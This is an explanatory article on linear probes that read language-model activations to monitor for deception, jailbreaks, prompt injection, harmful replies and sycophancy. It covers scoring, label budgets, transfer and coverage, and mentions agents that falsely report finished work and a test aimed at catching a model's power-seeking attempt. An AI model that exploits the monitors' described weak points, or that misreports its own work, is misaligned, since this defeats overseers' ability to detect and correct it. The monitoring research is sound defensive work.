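# Linear probes for detecting language model behaviour, how much data they need and how well they transfer

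## What a linear probe is and how it is scored

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, and turns them into a score for whether some behaviour is present. The behaviour might be deception, help with a cyberattack, or agreement with a user's false belief. The probe is linear because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The language model has to compute the activations anyway to reply, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

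*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they measured. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true, and Zou and colleagues looked for honesty in a similar way. By 2025, developers were testing probes as monitors that run while a model is in use. Anthropic reported that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. Google has since put probes into its Gemini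 models, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring.

### From text to a score

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a typical large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, so $x$ becomes $x + r(x)$. The running sum is called the residual stream, and "activation" here means its value for one token at one layer. Activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "opaque to a human reader" in their raw form.

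Layers also carry information forward from earlier tokens, so an activation depends on the whole preceding context as well as on the word at that position. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The paper builds two 56-token conversations, with an opening instruction that tells the assistant it is honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and the assistant's answer begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" and breaks off. The probe reads activations only at the seven tokens of this unfinished answer. Those tokens are identical in both conversations, so any difference in score has to come from what the model carried forward from the instruction. Two examples that differ only in the behaviour are called a contrast pair.

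*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a system for running probes during text generation, describes a probe for toxic comments. The training script runs the model on labelled comments, saves one residual-stream vector for each, and fits a set of weights to the saved vectors. Collecting the activations and training the probe took about four minutes on a laptop. The finished probe is then attached to layer 6 of the running model. When a user types "Shut up, you are a worthless idiot.", the model processes the message as usual, and the probe takes one vector at layer 6, computes the weighted sum and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The result is 0.991, above the threshold of 0.5, so the software stops the reply after a single token. A friendly message about a recipe scores 0.025, and the model answers it. These two prompts are easy to classify, and on held-out comments the probe ranked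 a toxic comment above a harmless one in only 82% to 85% of pairs.

Longer conversations give many vectors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) take one vector per token from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. A pooling rule, such as averaging, then reduces these vectors to one score for the text.

### Two ways to find the weights

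Every linear probe has a weight vector $w$ and scores an activation $x$ by the sum $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, sometimes with a constant $b$ added. The two standard estimators differ in how they compute $w$.

Logistic regression finds the weights by trial and correction. It converts the sum into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

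$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if training example $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The sum is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. During fitting, an example that already scores correctly and confidently barely moves the weights, while a badly misjudged one moves them a lot. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline that other monitoring methods have to beat.

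The last term is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant $\lambda$. It is needed because a probe usually has far more weights than training examples. With several thousand weights and a few hundred examples, many different weight vectors classify the training set perfectly, and many of those rely on patterns that occur in that set by chance. The penalty favours small weights spread over many dimensions, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this preference. Bajwa and Poesio use $\lambda = 10$, after rescaling each dimension to mean zero and unit variance so that the penalty treats all dimensions alike. The software library scikit-learn uses the inverse, $C$, so a smaller value means a stronger penalty. The search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a false optimum, so two people with the same data and penalty should end up with the same probe.

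Difference of means needs no search. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot x.$$

The weight vector points from the typical negative example to the typical positive one, and an activation scores higher the further it lies in that direction. With contrast pairs, subtracting one member's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common.

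Difference of means ignores how noisy each dimension is. Suppose activations had just two dimensions, independent and normally distributed. In dimension 1 the classes differ by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In dimension 2 they differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 4. Difference of means puts twice as much weight on dimension 2 because the gap there is twice as wide. The resulting probe ranks a random positive above a random negative about 67% of the time. Logistic regression with plenty of data puts nearly all the weight on dimension 1 and ranks about 93% of such pairs correctly. It needs the data because it has to learn which dimensions are reliable, and with few examples it can get this wrong, whereas difference of means only has to estimate two averages.

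### AUROC and recall at 1% false positives

The most common measure of a probe is the share of correctly ordered pairs in that example, called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare probes whose scores lie on different scales.

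A monitor also needs a threshold, above which it raises an alarm. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of positive examples that score above the threshold when the threshold lets through 1% of the negatives. The two measures can disagree badly. Take ten conversations, four with the behaviour and six without, and two probes that happen to give the same scores to the six negatives:

| | Scores of the 4 positives | Scores of the 6 negatives |
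|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.97, 0.88, 0.81, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.12, 0.05 |
| Probe B | 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.93, 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.12, 0.05 |

The four positives and six negatives form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one positive and one negative. With probe A, the positive at 0.97 scores higher than all six negatives and the other three positives each score higher than five, which gives 21 of 24 pairs and an AUROC of 0.875. With probe B, three positives score higher than all six negatives and the one at 0.35 scores higher than three, which also gives 21 of 24 pairs and the same AUROC.

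Now set the threshold. One percent of six negatives is less than one conversation, so no negative may raise an alarm and the threshold has to lie just above 0.93. Probe A then catches one positive of four, a recall of 25%. Probe B catches three, or 75%. A single harmless conversation with a very high score costs probe A most of its value as a monitor and hardly touches its AUROC. (Six negatives are of course far too few to measure a 1% rate. Even with 1,000, the threshold rests on the ten highest-scoring ones.)

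The top of the ranking matters so much because the behaviours being detected are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. If it catches half of the harmful conversations, roughly one alarm in 200 is real. AUROC gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that would flag half of all traffic.

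In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. Their probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the false positive rate is per turn and the recall is per run. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs of that length.

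The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens when a monitor flags an exchange. If the user is blocked, even 1% is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic limited the use of Anthropic's earlier system against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The newer system uses a linear probe only to pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flags 0.05% of traffic. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, which they consider too few for a monitor that works alone and whose mistakes directly affect users. As a first filter that takes little compute, the same probe could run at a false positive rate of 20% to 40% and catch far more. Developers also report catch rates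 at a given false positive rate for other kinds of monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a catch rate of 78% at 1% false positives for a method in which Claude judges its own conversations.

### Scarce labels and borrowed data

Both estimators need labelled examples of the behaviour, but well-trained models seldom show the behaviours people most want to detect. The AgentDecept tasks contained many temptations to deceive, yet nine models produced only 424 deceptive reports in 4,080 runs with a clear verdict. Claude Opus 5 produced none in 472. Evasive wording about a known problem, one of the benchmark's three types of deception, was the agreed label in only two runs across all nine models. A developer who wants a deception probe for a model that deceives as rarely as Opus 5 could run the entire benchmark and get no positive examples.

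Labels are also hard to produce. To tell a false report from a true one, someone has to compare it with the record of what the agent did. The AgentDecept judge, a language model, went through each run three times. Sometimes the people building a probe can't use the relevant text at all. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes to find personal data in messages for the Japanese firm Rakuten, but had no access to Rakuten's production data, so it trained them on synthetic text.

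Developers therefore train probes on substitute data. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write deceptive dialogues and honest counterparts from 12 scenario templates to add examples of the rarer types of deception. They then ran these dialogues and the real runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. This training data is off-policy, meaning that the model whose activations the probe receives did not write the text. In deployment, a monitor is usually applied to a model generating its own text, in conversations that were not written for training probes.

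Testing has to reflect this mismatch. Researchers usually hold back part of the dataset, often a fifth, and score the probe on it. These held-back examples are in-distribution, meaning they have the same source, format and topics as the training examples. Out-of-distribution data differ in at least one of these. Bajwa and Poesio train their probe for high-stakes situations on single messages written by GPT-4o and test it on real conversations with several turns. They train their probe for sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's false claim, on subjects such as cities and translations, and test it on arithmetic. A probe's practical value depends on how many labelled examples it needs and how much of its accuracy it keeps on data unlike those examples.

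A probe can score well in-distribution by detecting a correlate, some other feature that happens to accompany the behaviour in the training data. Early probes for truth failed on simple negations, which suggested that they had picked up something other than truth. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, words like "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label of some messages, so they filtered those messages out. Bajwa and Poesio keep the opening instruction out of their deception probe's input because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive". This removes the most obvious shortcut, but the probe could still be detecting that the model was told to deceive, rather than that it is deceiving. In 29% of the negative examples in their sycophancy data, the user is right and the assistant honestly agrees, so a probe that detects only agreement gets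 those examples wrong.

Without such examples, the error may not show until the probe is run on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes for harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a classifier that uses only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The threshold did not transfer either, so a cutoff that gives 1% false positives on one dataset can give a very different rate on another.

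## How many labelled examples a probe needs

Developers have trained useful probes on a few dozen examples, even though a probe has several thousand weights. Training only has to find a direction along which positive examples tend to score higher than negative ones. Even a rough estimate of that direction can rank new examples well, so the individual weights don't all need to be accurate.

### Why a few dozen can be enough

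For a difference-of-means probe, a short calculation shows how the score depends on the number of examples. Suppose the activations of each class follow a normal distribution around the class's own mean, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of $D$ dimensions. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the negative mean to the positive mean. The probe estimates both means from $n$ examples each, so each estimate has a random error of variance $1/n$ in every dimension, and the weight vector is

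$$w = \delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{2}{n} I_D\right).$$

The gap between the average positive score and the average negative score is $w \cdot \delta$. This is about $|\delta|^2$, because $\varepsilon$ points in a random direction and overlaps little with $\delta$. Within a class, the scores have a standard deviation of $|w|$, and $|w|^2$ is about $|\delta|^2 + 2D/n$, since each of the $D$ dimensions adds an error of about $2/n$. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio, usually written $d'$:

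$$d' \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{|\delta|^2 + 2D/n}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because AUROC compares two examples, and both are noisy.

If the gap $|\delta|$ is 4, a probe trained on unlimited data would reach an AUROC of 0.998. With 5,000 dimensions, 10 examples per class give an AUROC of about 0.64, 100 give 0.85 and 1,000 give 0.99. With only 50 dimensions, 10 examples per class already give 0.99. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real model. The formula contains $D$ and $n$ only as the ratio $D/n$, so cutting the dimensions a hundredfold has the same effect on AUROC as increasing the labels a hundredfold.

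Activations do have thousands of dimensions, but they don't vary equally in all of them. A common way to count the dimensions that matter is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) computes for the residual stream at each layer:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of the data. Fifty directions with equal variance give 50. One direction with variance 9 and nine with variance 1 give $18^2/90 = 3.6$, although all ten vary. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) argues that the number of examples needed grows with this kind of intrinsic dimension, whatever the nominal size of the representation.

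*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in the activations of six open models with roughly 5,000 dimensions, including Gemma-3-27B-IT from 2025. That analysis pooled activations from all layers, so some of the variance is the difference between layers, which is absent from the data for a single-layer probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that some models need only one or two components for 50% to 90% of the variance at their middle layers, while others need hundreds at every depth. The very low counts come from a few outlier dimensions with huge values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and don't mean that the model has a simple representation of deception or harm. Rescaling each dimension to unit variance stops these outliers from dominating.

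For these reasons, a model's participation ratio can't simply be used as $D$ in the formula. The derivation also assumes that each extra dimension adds a unit of noise, so extra dimensions always make learning harder. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) derives a similar formula for learning from a few examples by class means, but measures the gap between classes relative to the total spread of a class. For a given total spread, more dimensions help, because less of the noise falls along the direction that separates the classes. The total noise in the estimated weights, rather than the number of dimensions itself, raises the need for data. *When predict can also explain* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by adding noise-only dimensions to a difference-of-means learner, whose error rises with the noise and falls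 with the number of examples per class.

The formula also explains why two good probes for the same behaviour can have quite different weights. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes ten logistic regression probes for toxic comments, each trained on a separate set of 500. The average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). In the illustration, two difference-of-means probes trained on separate data have a cosine of about $|\delta|^2/(|\delta|^2 + 2D/n)$. With $|\delta| = 4$, a cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. The errors in the two weight vectors are mostly in directions that have little effect on the ranking. The different samples are the more likely cause of the differences between the paper's probes. The paper partly attributes them to training runs that end in different local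 minima, but logistic regression does not have different local minima. A developer should therefore not read much into the individual weights of a probe trained on a few hundred examples, even if it scores well.

### Measured learning curves

How well real probes perform with a few dozen examples depends on the behaviour. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured learning curves, which plot a probe's test score against its number of training examples, for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that would harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The tests use 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, called splits. The four high-stakes splits are the ones McKenzie and colleagues used for their probes. Each of the six instruction splits contains one way to fail, such as refusing a harmless question,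 contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again. In these six splits, the good and the bad reply follow the same user message, so a probe cannot use the topic to separate them.

Four language models wrote the training conversations, 600 per concept and prompt. Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, half positive and half negative, with eight random draws for most sample sizes. The main results are for layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, with further curves for Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives the AUROC on Gemma, averaged over the four generators, for prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test.

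| Training examples | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Saturation point | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 or more |

The saturation point is the smallest number of examples beyond which doubling the data never adds more than 0.01 AUROC. Two of the four instruction curves had not reached it at 590 examples. In principle, a probe could do equally well on all three concepts. When Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on the test distributions, with cross-validation, it scored about 0.98 for each. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports an independent learning curve in the same range. Its probes for factual errors on Qwen-3-8B reached a useful AUROC at about 128 to 256 labelled examples and gained little afterwards.

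Saturation points are a crude measure, because random variation between draws can move one by a step. Checkervarty therefore also fitted a smooth curve to each set of scores:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}.$$

$L$ is the score the curve starts from, $U$ the level it approaches, and $k$ its steepness. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total gain. Its median was 22 examples each for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. A developer will want more than half the gain. With a steepness of 1, a probe has made a share of $n/(n+m)$ of its gain after $n$ examples, so reaching 90% takes nine times the half-gain size.

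The half-gain size depended mostly on what the probe was for. Over 383 curves, the concept and the split together explained 42% to 45% of the variance in its logarithm. The generator, the probed model and the amount of detail in the prompt together explained under 10%, and much of the rest was noise. Within the six instruction splits, though, the generator explained 22% to 25% of the variance, slightly more than the split did. The generator and prompt also affect a probe's final performance, which more data does not always improve. When the prompt described only the concept, the performance of instruction probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's conversations fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

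The half-gain sizes are less certain than the medians suggest. On a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for $m$ spans more than a factor of ten. The analysis also leaves out 68 flat curves, 49 of them from instruction probes that never beat chance, so 164 is if anything too low. A more important problem for anyone deciding how many labels to collect is that even the probes with 10 training examples relied on additional labels. Training stopped when the score on a separate development set stopped improving, and those sets held between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations. Someone with only 80 labels in total could not set aside a development set of that size.

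The order of the concepts is much more reliable than the sizes. It held on the smaller probed models, except that the probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct hardly learned instruction following. It also held when Checkervarty trained on real conversations from the same sources as the test. With 80 of these conversations, the instruction probe scored 0.18 lower than with 300, while the high-stakes probe scored 0.06 lower than with 590.

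### When the words do not give the label away

Wu and Wei (2026) used much larger training sets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, with between 32 and a million labels. They first examined 26 public safety datasets and could check 14 of them for word cues. On all 14, a classifier that counts words but ignores their order reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B had a median AUROC of 0.90 on the same datasets after 32 labels. A steep learning curve on such data may only mean that the label is easy to guess from a few words.

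The six datasets are built from contrast pairs. In one truth pair, for example, the first statement says that a man served in the United States Army and the second says that he served in the Marine Corps. A policy pair shows the same content twice with different rules, and the content breaks only one of them. For general harm, a language model wrote each harmful request along with a harmless version that keeps most of its words, such as a question about printing twenty-pound notes and one about printing stage money. The jailbreak examples put these requests inside known jailbreak prompts, and the prompt injection examples put them inside emails, web pages and tool outputs.

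The table shows how many labelled examples a probe needed on two Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The probe is linear but reads every layer at every token, following the design in Constitutional Classifiers++.

| Task | 7B model, AUROC 0.80 | 7B model, AUROC 0.90 | 72B model, AUROC 0.80 | 72B model, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
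| Sycophancy | 870 | 3,000 | 280 | 780 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| Truth | 6,200 | not reached | 480 | 2,900 |

"Not reached" means a million labels were not enough. The last increase in AUROC can require far more labels than all the earlier ones. For policy violations, going from 0.80 to 0.90 took about 80 times as many labels on both models. That dataset's labels come from a mix of human votes, category lists and language model judgements. They are probably noisier than the other datasets' labels, which would make the last errors hard to remove.

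Larger models needed fewer labels. Wu and Wei measure a probe by its error $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$ and find that it follows a simple law for a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe with $n$ labels:

$$E(N, n) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + n\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}.$$

A probe's error falls from 0.5 with no labels to a floor $E(N)$ with many labels, and this floor is lower for larger models. The error is halfway to the floor at $n = B/\sqrt{N}$ labels, which corresponds to the half-gain size in Checkervarty's curves. For truth on Qwen2.5, separate fits put the halfway point at 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. Newer model families need fewer labels at the same size. For an 8B model, the law puts the halfway point at about 1,200 labels for Qwen2.5, 440 for Gemma-4 and 140 for Qwen3.5. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful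 of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) also found that a spam probe often needs fewer positive examples on larger models.

The label counts are large partly because of the type of probe. On a 7B model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights, while logistic regression on the last token of one layer has 3,584. With the constants Wu and Wei fitted to this simpler probe, the halfway point on truth for an 8B Qwen2.5 model drops from 1,200 labels to about 110. But its curve is also flatter, so covering 90% of the distance would still take about 4,000 labels. On the 32B model, the last-token probe did better than the all-layer probe up to about 9,100 labels.

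These results limit how far Checkervarty's figures generalise. One of the instruction splits pairs a real answer with a templated refusal. A probe can tell these apart by a few words, so a handful of examples is enough. Contrast pairs for truth have no such cue, and on small models a probe trained on a few dozen labels does little better than chance.

### The coverage test

Difficulty does not seem to explain why instruction following needs several times as much data as the other two concepts. Checkervarty tested 118 properties of the test data, including several measures of difficulty, and none predicted a split's half-gain size better than the concept did. The split with unjustified refusals was the easiest by every measure, yet it had the third-largest half-gain size when the probe learned from a mixed training set.

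The alternative is that examples of one kind of instruction failure teach the probe little about the other kinds. The coverage test separates these explanations in four steps:

1. Tag every training conversation with its kind. Here a kind is one of the situations in the test splits, so instruction following has six and the other concepts have four each.
2. Pick a target kind and cut three training sets from the same data: only conversations of that kind, the whole mix, and the mix without that kind.
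3. Train probes of increasing size on each set, test them all on the target kind, and fit the half-gain size of each curve.
4. Compare the curves. $R$ is the half-gain size on the whole mix divided by the half-gain size on the target kind alone. $G$ is the gain that the mix without the target kind delivers, as a share of the gain from the whole mix.

Suppose a mix contains six kinds of conversation in equal parts, and only the target kind is useful for training the probe. The probe then needs six times as many conversations from the mix as from the target kind alone, so $R$ is 6. If all six kinds are equally useful, the probe needs the same number from either source, and $R$ is 1.

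A further statistic, $T$, comes from training a probe on one kind and measuring its AUROC on the other kinds in the same dataset, so it requires no learning curves. The table gives the medians for generated conversations, with those for real conversations in brackets.

| | Instruction following | Harmful reply | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, target kind alone | 11 (17) | 7 (9) | 7 (12) |
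| Half-gain size, whole mix | 117 (75) | 18 (20) | 8 (16) |
| $R$ | 5.3 (4.7) | 2.1 (2.5) | 1.2 (1.5) |
| $G$ | 0.67 (0.51) | 0.90 (0.76) | 0.95 (0.95) |
| $T$ | 0.80 (0.59) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.98 (0.87) |

A probe for a single kind needs about 7 to 17 examples, whatever the concept. On generated data, instruction-following probes needed about ten times as many examples as the other probes when the kinds were mixed, but only 1.6 times as many when the examples were all of one kind. On the logarithmic scale that Checkervarty uses, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other two concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data.

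The number of kinds does not explain this, because the four high-stakes kinds also differ greatly from one another, including chatbot conversations, surgical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and agents that call tools. Inside the model, the kinds of each concept also have nearly unrelated difference-of-means directions. A probe trained on one kind can still work on another if the other kind's classes lie far enough apart. In the notation of the earlier illustration, a probe whose direction has a cosine of $c$ with the $\delta$ of another kind gets $d' = c\,|\delta|$ there. With $|\delta| = 8$ and a cosine of only 0.3, the AUROC is about 0.96, so comparing the directions of two probes is a poor substitute for testing one on the other's data.

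Some individual splits gave odd results. For one split of harmful replies, built from ordinary chatbot requests, a probe trained on the generated conversations of the matching kind did worse than one trained on the rest of the data. For the instruction split in which the assistant repeats an earlier answer, $R$ was 32, above the theoretical limit of 6. Individual values of $R$ can be off by a factor of ten, so only the medians deserve much trust.

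### A budgeting rule

Few developers will fit dozens of learning curves before they start to collect data. $T$ is cheaper, because it takes only a small tagged dataset. Checkervarty estimates $R$ from it by drawing a straight line between the two extremes. If a probe trained on one kind is perfect on the others, $T = 1$ and $R$ should be 1. If it is at chance on them, $T = 0.5$ and $R$ should equal the number of kinds $K$. The line is

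$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

For instruction following on generated data, $K = 6$ and $T = 0.80$, so $\hat{R} = 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.20 = 3$, while the measured median was about 5. For high-stakes situations, $K = 4$ and $T = 0.98$, so $\hat{R} = 1.1$, while the measured value was 1.2. The half-gain size for the whole dataset is then $\hat{R}$ times the 7 to 17 examples that one kind needs.

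On real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured $R$ for 12 of 14 splits. On generated ones, it was that close for 8 of 13, and the other five estimates were all too low. This is probably because conversations from one generator resemble each other more than real ones do, so transfer between them looks better than it is. A probe trained on one generated kind of high-stakes conversation had a median AUROC of 0.98 on the other generated kinds, but only 0.80 on the real test splits. The rule's error can also be larger for the half-gain size than for $R$. For instruction following on generated data, the rule gives 33 examples (11 per kind, times 3), but the measured half-gain size for the whole mix was 117.

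The rule is based on three concepts, one type of linear probe and, for the coverage test, one probed model. $T$ ranks the concepts correctly but does not show which kind within a concept will need the most data. Checkervarty considers the estimate good to within a factor of two or three, so a developer can use it to choose between collecting 100 examples and 1,000, but not between 100 and 200.

### Many kinds or many examples of each

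The common advice is to label only a few examples from each of many kinds of data. The best-known support for this is *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in Llama-2-7B-chat. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions that invite false answers, was right 82% of the time on that dataset and 54% on eight others, where 50% is chance. When they trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task instead, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose to about 70%. Accuracy generally went up as they added tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

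Ten examples from each of 41 datasets is 410 labelled examples in total, more than most of the saturation points in Checkervarty's curves. Liu and colleagues also chose which parts of the model to read by accuracy on 100 further labelled examples from each dataset. The resulting 70% accuracy is not high. Logistic regression reached 79% with training examples from the test datasets, so much of the remaining error came from kinds of data missing from training. More examples of the existing kinds could not make up for that.

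With these qualifications, the two studies agree quite well. If a single kind needs roughly 7 to 17 examples to make half its gain, then 10 from each of 41 datasets is a reasonable amount, and the other 790 would add little. Checkervarty's results also show when the advice matters. With 60 labels for instruction following, ten examples of each of the six kinds would bring every kind near its half-gain size, at least if examples of the other kinds do no harm. Sixty examples of one kind would cover that kind well, but in the real data such a probe had a median AUROC of only 0.59 on the other five. Using a single kind matters less for high-stakes situations, where a probe trained on one real kind still scored 0.87 on the rest.

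Developers seldom know in advance which sort of concept they have, so varied examples are the safer choice. But variety does not remove the need for many labels. The hard tasks in Wu and Wei's data already included 37 types of fact and 261 jailbreak wrappers, and probes for these tasks kept improving over thousands of labels.

### Sizing a labelling budget

The following procedure combines these results. Its numbers are starting points for a linear probe on one layer of a model with at least several billion parameters.

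1. Set aside the test data first, from real use if possible, and keep it out of every later decision. A threshold for 1% false positives needs at least 1,000 negatives, so the test set may well be larger than the training set.

2. List the kinds of conversation in which the behaviour can occur. For a monitor of AI agents, these might be false reports of finished work, invented test results, hidden errors, unauthorised purchases and misleading emails.

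3. Collect about 40 examples of each kind, half positive and half negative. Fit a classifier on word counts as well as the probe. If the word counts do nearly as well, the negatives are too easy, and any learning curve drawn from them will look too good. Replace them with negatives that share the wording of the positives before going on.

4. Train a probe on each kind, score it on all the others, and average the results to get $T$. With five kinds, each probe is scored on 160 examples, and the sampling error of one such AUROC is about 0.035 when the true value is 0.8. Use real examples here if there are any, because generated ones tend to make $T$ too high.

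5. Compute $\hat{R}$ and multiply it by the need of a single kind, about 12 examples. Multiply by nine to get from half of the gain to 90%. With five kinds and $T = 0.75$, $\hat{R}$ is 3, the half-gain size is 36 and the first target is about 320 examples. Since the rule can be too low by a factor of three, keep enough money for about 1,000. With the generated data in Checkervarty's study, this calculation gives 70 to 210 examples for high-stakes situations, 120 to 360 for harmful replies and 300 to 890 for instruction following, close to the measured saturation points. The agreement is partly built in, because the sizes and the factor of three come from the same study.

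6. Label in batches that double the training set, spread evenly over the kinds, and plot the test score for each kind separately on a development set. Average several random draws at each size, since a single draw can easily move by more than the 0.01 that counts as progress. Include the development set in the budget. If it is too small to choose settings with, fix the penalty and the layer in advance.

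7. Stop when a doubling no longer helps, and compare the score with the ceiling, the score of a probe trained and cross-validated on the target distribution. If the curve has flattened well below it, more examples of the same sort will not close the gap, and the money is better spent on a missing kind or on more realistic data. If the curve is still rising after 1,000 examples, the behaviour may be closer to Wu and Wei's truth and jailbreak tasks. In that case, fit their two laws to at least three smaller models from the same family before buying more labels. In their tests, the laws predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

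## Training with only a few examples of the behaviour

Some behaviours are so rare that a developer has between one and ten confirmed examples and no practical way to get more. The budgeting procedure above doesn't cover this case, because it starts from about 20 positive examples of each kind. But normal conversations are available by the thousand. The developer can try to make more use of these, or write artificial examples of the behaviour.

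### Early probes from one example or none

The earliest test, from 2023, used Llama-2-7B-Chat to see whether a probe trained on artificial misbehaviour might catch a model's first real attempt to seize power. People would review the 1% of the model's actions that the probe scored as most suspicious. Advice on how to commit theft stood in for such attempts. For the positive examples, GPT-4 wrote questions and an uncensored model answered them, which gave 43 answers with theft advice. The negative examples were 1,000 ordinary exchanges from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. The probe was a logistic regression with strong regularisation, applied to activations from halfway through the network. Each text's score was the highest score of any token in the answer after the first four.

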